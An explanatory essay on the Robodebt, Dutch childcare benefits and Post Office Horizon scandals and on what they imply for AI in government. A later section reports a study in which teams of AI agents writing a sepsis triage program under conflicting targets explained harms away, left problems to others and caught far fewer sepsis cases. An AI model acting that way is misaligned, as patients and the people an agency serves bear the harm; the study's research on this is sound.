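Once the scheme was running, almost every safeguard detected the problem, but none stopped it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers and then with the head of the department. In January 2017 the acting head asked for legal advice, but the Commission found that the permanent head had the work stopped. Officials withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, and then quoted the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. Consultants at PwC had almost finished a critical report when the department decided not to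 receive it. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt. The department accepted the loss without appealing but kept averaging other people's incomes.

Investigators have disagreed about how much of this was deliberate. In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought "a stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which heard witnesses and obtained internal emails, found "dishonesty and collusion". In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the other department in 2015 and one by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017, and four had not. The anti-corruption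 commission did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

Most of the people involved were therefore not corrupt by that standard. They wanted to deliver the promised savings, or avoided asking a question whose answer could have ended the scheme.

### Childcare benefits and Post Office accounts

The Dutch tax authority reimbursed working parents for most of their childcare costs. Between about 2005 and 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Officials read the law as all or nothing. If parents should have contributed €1,200 in a year and could prove only €1,100, the authority might demand the whole benefit back, perhaps €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

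The Dutch tax authority used software to help choose which childcare benefit applications to investigate. From 2013, a model trained on past cases scored applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials who checked the high-scoring applications didn't see the reasons for the score. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors ignored it. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

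In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as contractors, had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed, even if a bug had caused it. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft and false accounting.

Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it didn't. A subpostmaster could hardly produce that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

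The presumption that a computer is right can fail badly in the cases that reach a court, even when the computer is reliable. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts on 300 days a year, and the software is right 99.9% of the time. It would still produce 3,000 false results a year. If all of these are false shortfalls and there are also 500 real thefts, about 86% of the reported shortfalls are software errors, and someone who trusts the computer would be wrong about most of the accused.

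The public inquiry into Horizon published the first part of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that Post Office managers should have known the system was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). *Will anyone be held to account for the Post Office scandal?* (The Spectator Australia, 2025) reports that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The Post Office's chair admits in *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

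The technical faults differed. Horizon had bugs, while Robodebt's software correctly carried out an unlawful instruction. But in all three countries, the institution treated a computer's output as sufficient grounds for a demand and left the accused to disprove it, often with records they had lost or never had. Shifting the burden of proof also hid the errors, because when people paid a debt they couldn't disprove, the case looked like a success.

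### What carries over to advanced AI

None of these systems used advanced AI. The central step in Robodebt was a division that a schoolchild could check.

A capable model would very probably notice the mistake if someone asked it to review the plan. AI agents could also have asked employers for the missing payslips and calculated each fortnight separately, which would have removed the practical reason for averaging. People who received a letter could have used AI to check the calculation and write an appeal. These would all be large improvements.

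The Australian department already knew of problems with its scheme. It had legal advice, complaints from staff and a comparison showing that the method gave different results. A critical report from an AI could have been shelved, as PwC's was.

AI could also make bad decisions harder to challenge. Robodebt applied one formula to everyone, so a single court case could invalidate hundreds of thousands of debts. If a model weighed each file differently and wrote a plausible explanation for each debt, lawyers might have to contest the debts one at a time. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so experts can examine them. Experts could quickly find the flaw in a published averaging formula. Publishing a large AI model would reveal much less, so outsiders would also need to test it on thousands of invented cases and look for patterns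 in its errors.

### How flexible rules become rigid

Institutions can also fail by blocking useful technology or imposing excessive procedure on it. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes how a flexible law becomes rigid as it passes down a hierarchy.

Her main example is a US law on information security. It gives government software teams a list of about 300 security controls, from which a competent team should choose the ones that suit its project. In practice, teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch. This can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing, so the software may end up less secure.

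Competent officials can still end up requiring all 300 controls, including irrelevant ones. People at several levels must sign off on a launch, and most of them can't judge which controls are irrelevant. If attackers break in later, an official who approved a shorter list will look careless, but one who insisted on all 300 will not. Even if each of eight people independently has a 90% chance of approving the shorter list, all eight will approve it only 43% of the time.

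Pahlka expected AI safeguards to harden in the same way. One policymaker told researchers on a health data programme that they could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out most data analysis. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for public consultation and a way to opt out. Read literally, this could have applied to the machines that have sorted handwritten envelopes for the Postal Service since the 1960s. Federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, by which time any AI product would be obsolete.

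The prediction looks too pessimistic so far. GAO counted 32 uses of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, when Biden's order was in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The count doesn't show whether the projects were any good, or how many others the safeguards prevented.

Robodebt also seems to contradict the theory, because the law was strict and officials loosened it. Both cases make sense if officials mostly follow whichever reading of the rules protects them from blame. A security officer gets blamed for leaving out a control, whereas officials at the Australian department faced pressure over missed savings targets. If so, writing more safeguards for AI won't help much unless someone's career suffers when the safeguards fail to protect people. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, which an agency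 could treat as a checklist without protecting people any better.

### What evaluations of government AI have found

Most published evaluations of generative AI in government are about office work. In the largest British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions later compared users with colleagues who didn't have the tool and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day.

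Both figures come from surveys, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without the tool. The Department for Business and Trade looked for effects on output in its own trial and reported in August 2025 finding no robust evidence of higher productivity. Its staff wrote summaries and emails faster and better with Copilot, but their spreadsheet analysis was slower and worse. The tools in these trials are now about two years old, and current models are far better at spreadsheets.

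Results have been clearer on tasks where people can check the output. In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials who checked its work found it had identified nearly the same themes as they had.

In January 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service was letting clinicians use generative AI chat tools without a formal system for tracking the risks to patients.

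None of these evaluations measured whether AI made benefits decisions more accurate, which would be the most useful evidence for choosing between the repair and entrenchment views. Time savings don't show which view is right, because an agency could use the extra time to correct mistakes or to send out more letters that contain errors.

Even large time savings may not reach the public. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, warns of "faster inefficiency" and gives the example of US federal pensions, which have relied on paper files stored underground in Pennsylvania. If a case takes 60 days and typing in the data takes five of them, an AI that reads scanned files instantly still leaves a 55-day wait. Lewis also thinks that AI which could run a government without well-organised institutions is very far off. That claim is less convincing now because agents already handle long tasks that seemed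 out of reach a year ago, although someone would still have to fetch the paper files.

### Teams of AI agents that don't check

Replacing the officials with AI agents would not necessarily remove faults like these. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that all ran on the same model, and found that the teams often behaved less safely.

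In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both targets. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Agents therefore had to choose between overspending and leaving patients to die. The researchers scored each program by the share of sepsis cases it caught.

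Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a team did, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6.

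More capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company can't safely predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

The researchers had another model read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned part, and sometimes explained a problem away or left it to others. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these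 three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's code did not close the gap, and neither did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system.

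Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks they designed to include a conflict. A hospital might also have good reasons to keep to its budget, so the decision with the higher safety score isn't always better. But the results show that a group of well-behaved agents can reproduce a familiar fault of bureaucracies even though the agents have no careers to protect.

The department running Robodebt had a chief lawyer whose job included warning executives that the scheme might be unlawful. The Royal Commission inferred that the lawyer kept quiet because those executives did not want to hear it. A safety lead therefore needs enough independence to overrule the people in charge, as well as formal responsibility. In a third set of tests, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, the researchers placed an ethics lead outside the chain of command. With this arrangement, teams running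 on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on ethics than a single agent. An agency could do the same, but its managers would still write the ethics lead's instructions.

Teams of AI agents have a big advantage over government departments because they can be rerun many times to find out which structure catches an unlawful scheme, and a department can't. The researchers ran most versions of each team about 30 times and compared the outcomes.

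### Does slow procedure protect people?

The Australian and Dutch schemes might suggest that agencies should keep people in charge of decisions, even if decisions then take longer. But some think slow procedures run by people mostly preserve mistakes.

Defenders of friction can point out that a bad policy needs many people to carry it out, and any of them may notice the problem or refuse. In November 1989, an East German officer at a Berlin checkpoint opened the gate to a crowd without orders, whereas an automated gate would have stayed shut. Writers on gradual disempowerment worry about losing this protection. Taylor and Palmen both noticed that something was wrong because they were handling real cases or reading real files, and both left written warnings that investigators later used.

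Slowness also limits the damage while the warnings make their way up. If staff review 400 cases a week and get half of them wrong, and the agency takes two years to admit it, they will have wronged 20,800 people. An automated system that handles 20,000 cases a week with the same error rate would wrong that many in about two weeks. To keep the harm from growing, the agency would have to find and stop the error 50 times as fast, yet Australia took more than four years to stop Robodebt.

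Critics of friction start with how bad the existing service is. When Canada's auditor general tested the tax agency's call centres in 2025, human staff answered only 17% of general questions about individual taxes correctly. In her Senate testimony, Pahlka cited the high error rates in American food aid and argued that in many areas the status quo is "frankly not worth protecting". A wrong refusal by an overworked clerk does the same harm as one by a computer, but attracts less attention because nobody sees the pattern. Delay also does harm, since people in a backlog have no money while they wait.

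In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025), Pahlka hoped that AI would free caseworkers from paperwork so they could listen to their clients, and said that people currently want to know they are dealing with a human. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that if an AI judged benefit cases more fairly than a human official, people should have to accept it even if they disliked it.

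Critics can also cite the scandals as evidence. Lawyers, judges and managers kept the Horizon prosecutions going for years. In 2017 the Australian minister responsible for Robodebt added a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, and the unlawful debts continued for more than two years. The employees who carried out that step had little power to refuse, so they slowed the scheme without making it lawful.

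The evidence supports some kinds of friction more than others. Robodebt spared the agency from investigating and left people to search for payslips from years before. A better rule would put that work back on the agency. AI could approve a claim immediately if the records support it, but before refusing a claim or demanding money back, the agency would need evidence and approval from a named official with the authority to say no. This would have stopped most Robodebt letters, because the agency had no evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight.

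Under such a rule, some quick approvals would be wrong, and recovering the money would take longer. Officials who see thousands of correct AI recommendations may also start signing everything. AI might eventually do the checking better than they can, and developers could train a model to refuse an unlawful order and report it. But the agency would choose which model to buy, and an agency under pressure to find savings might prefer one that refused less often.
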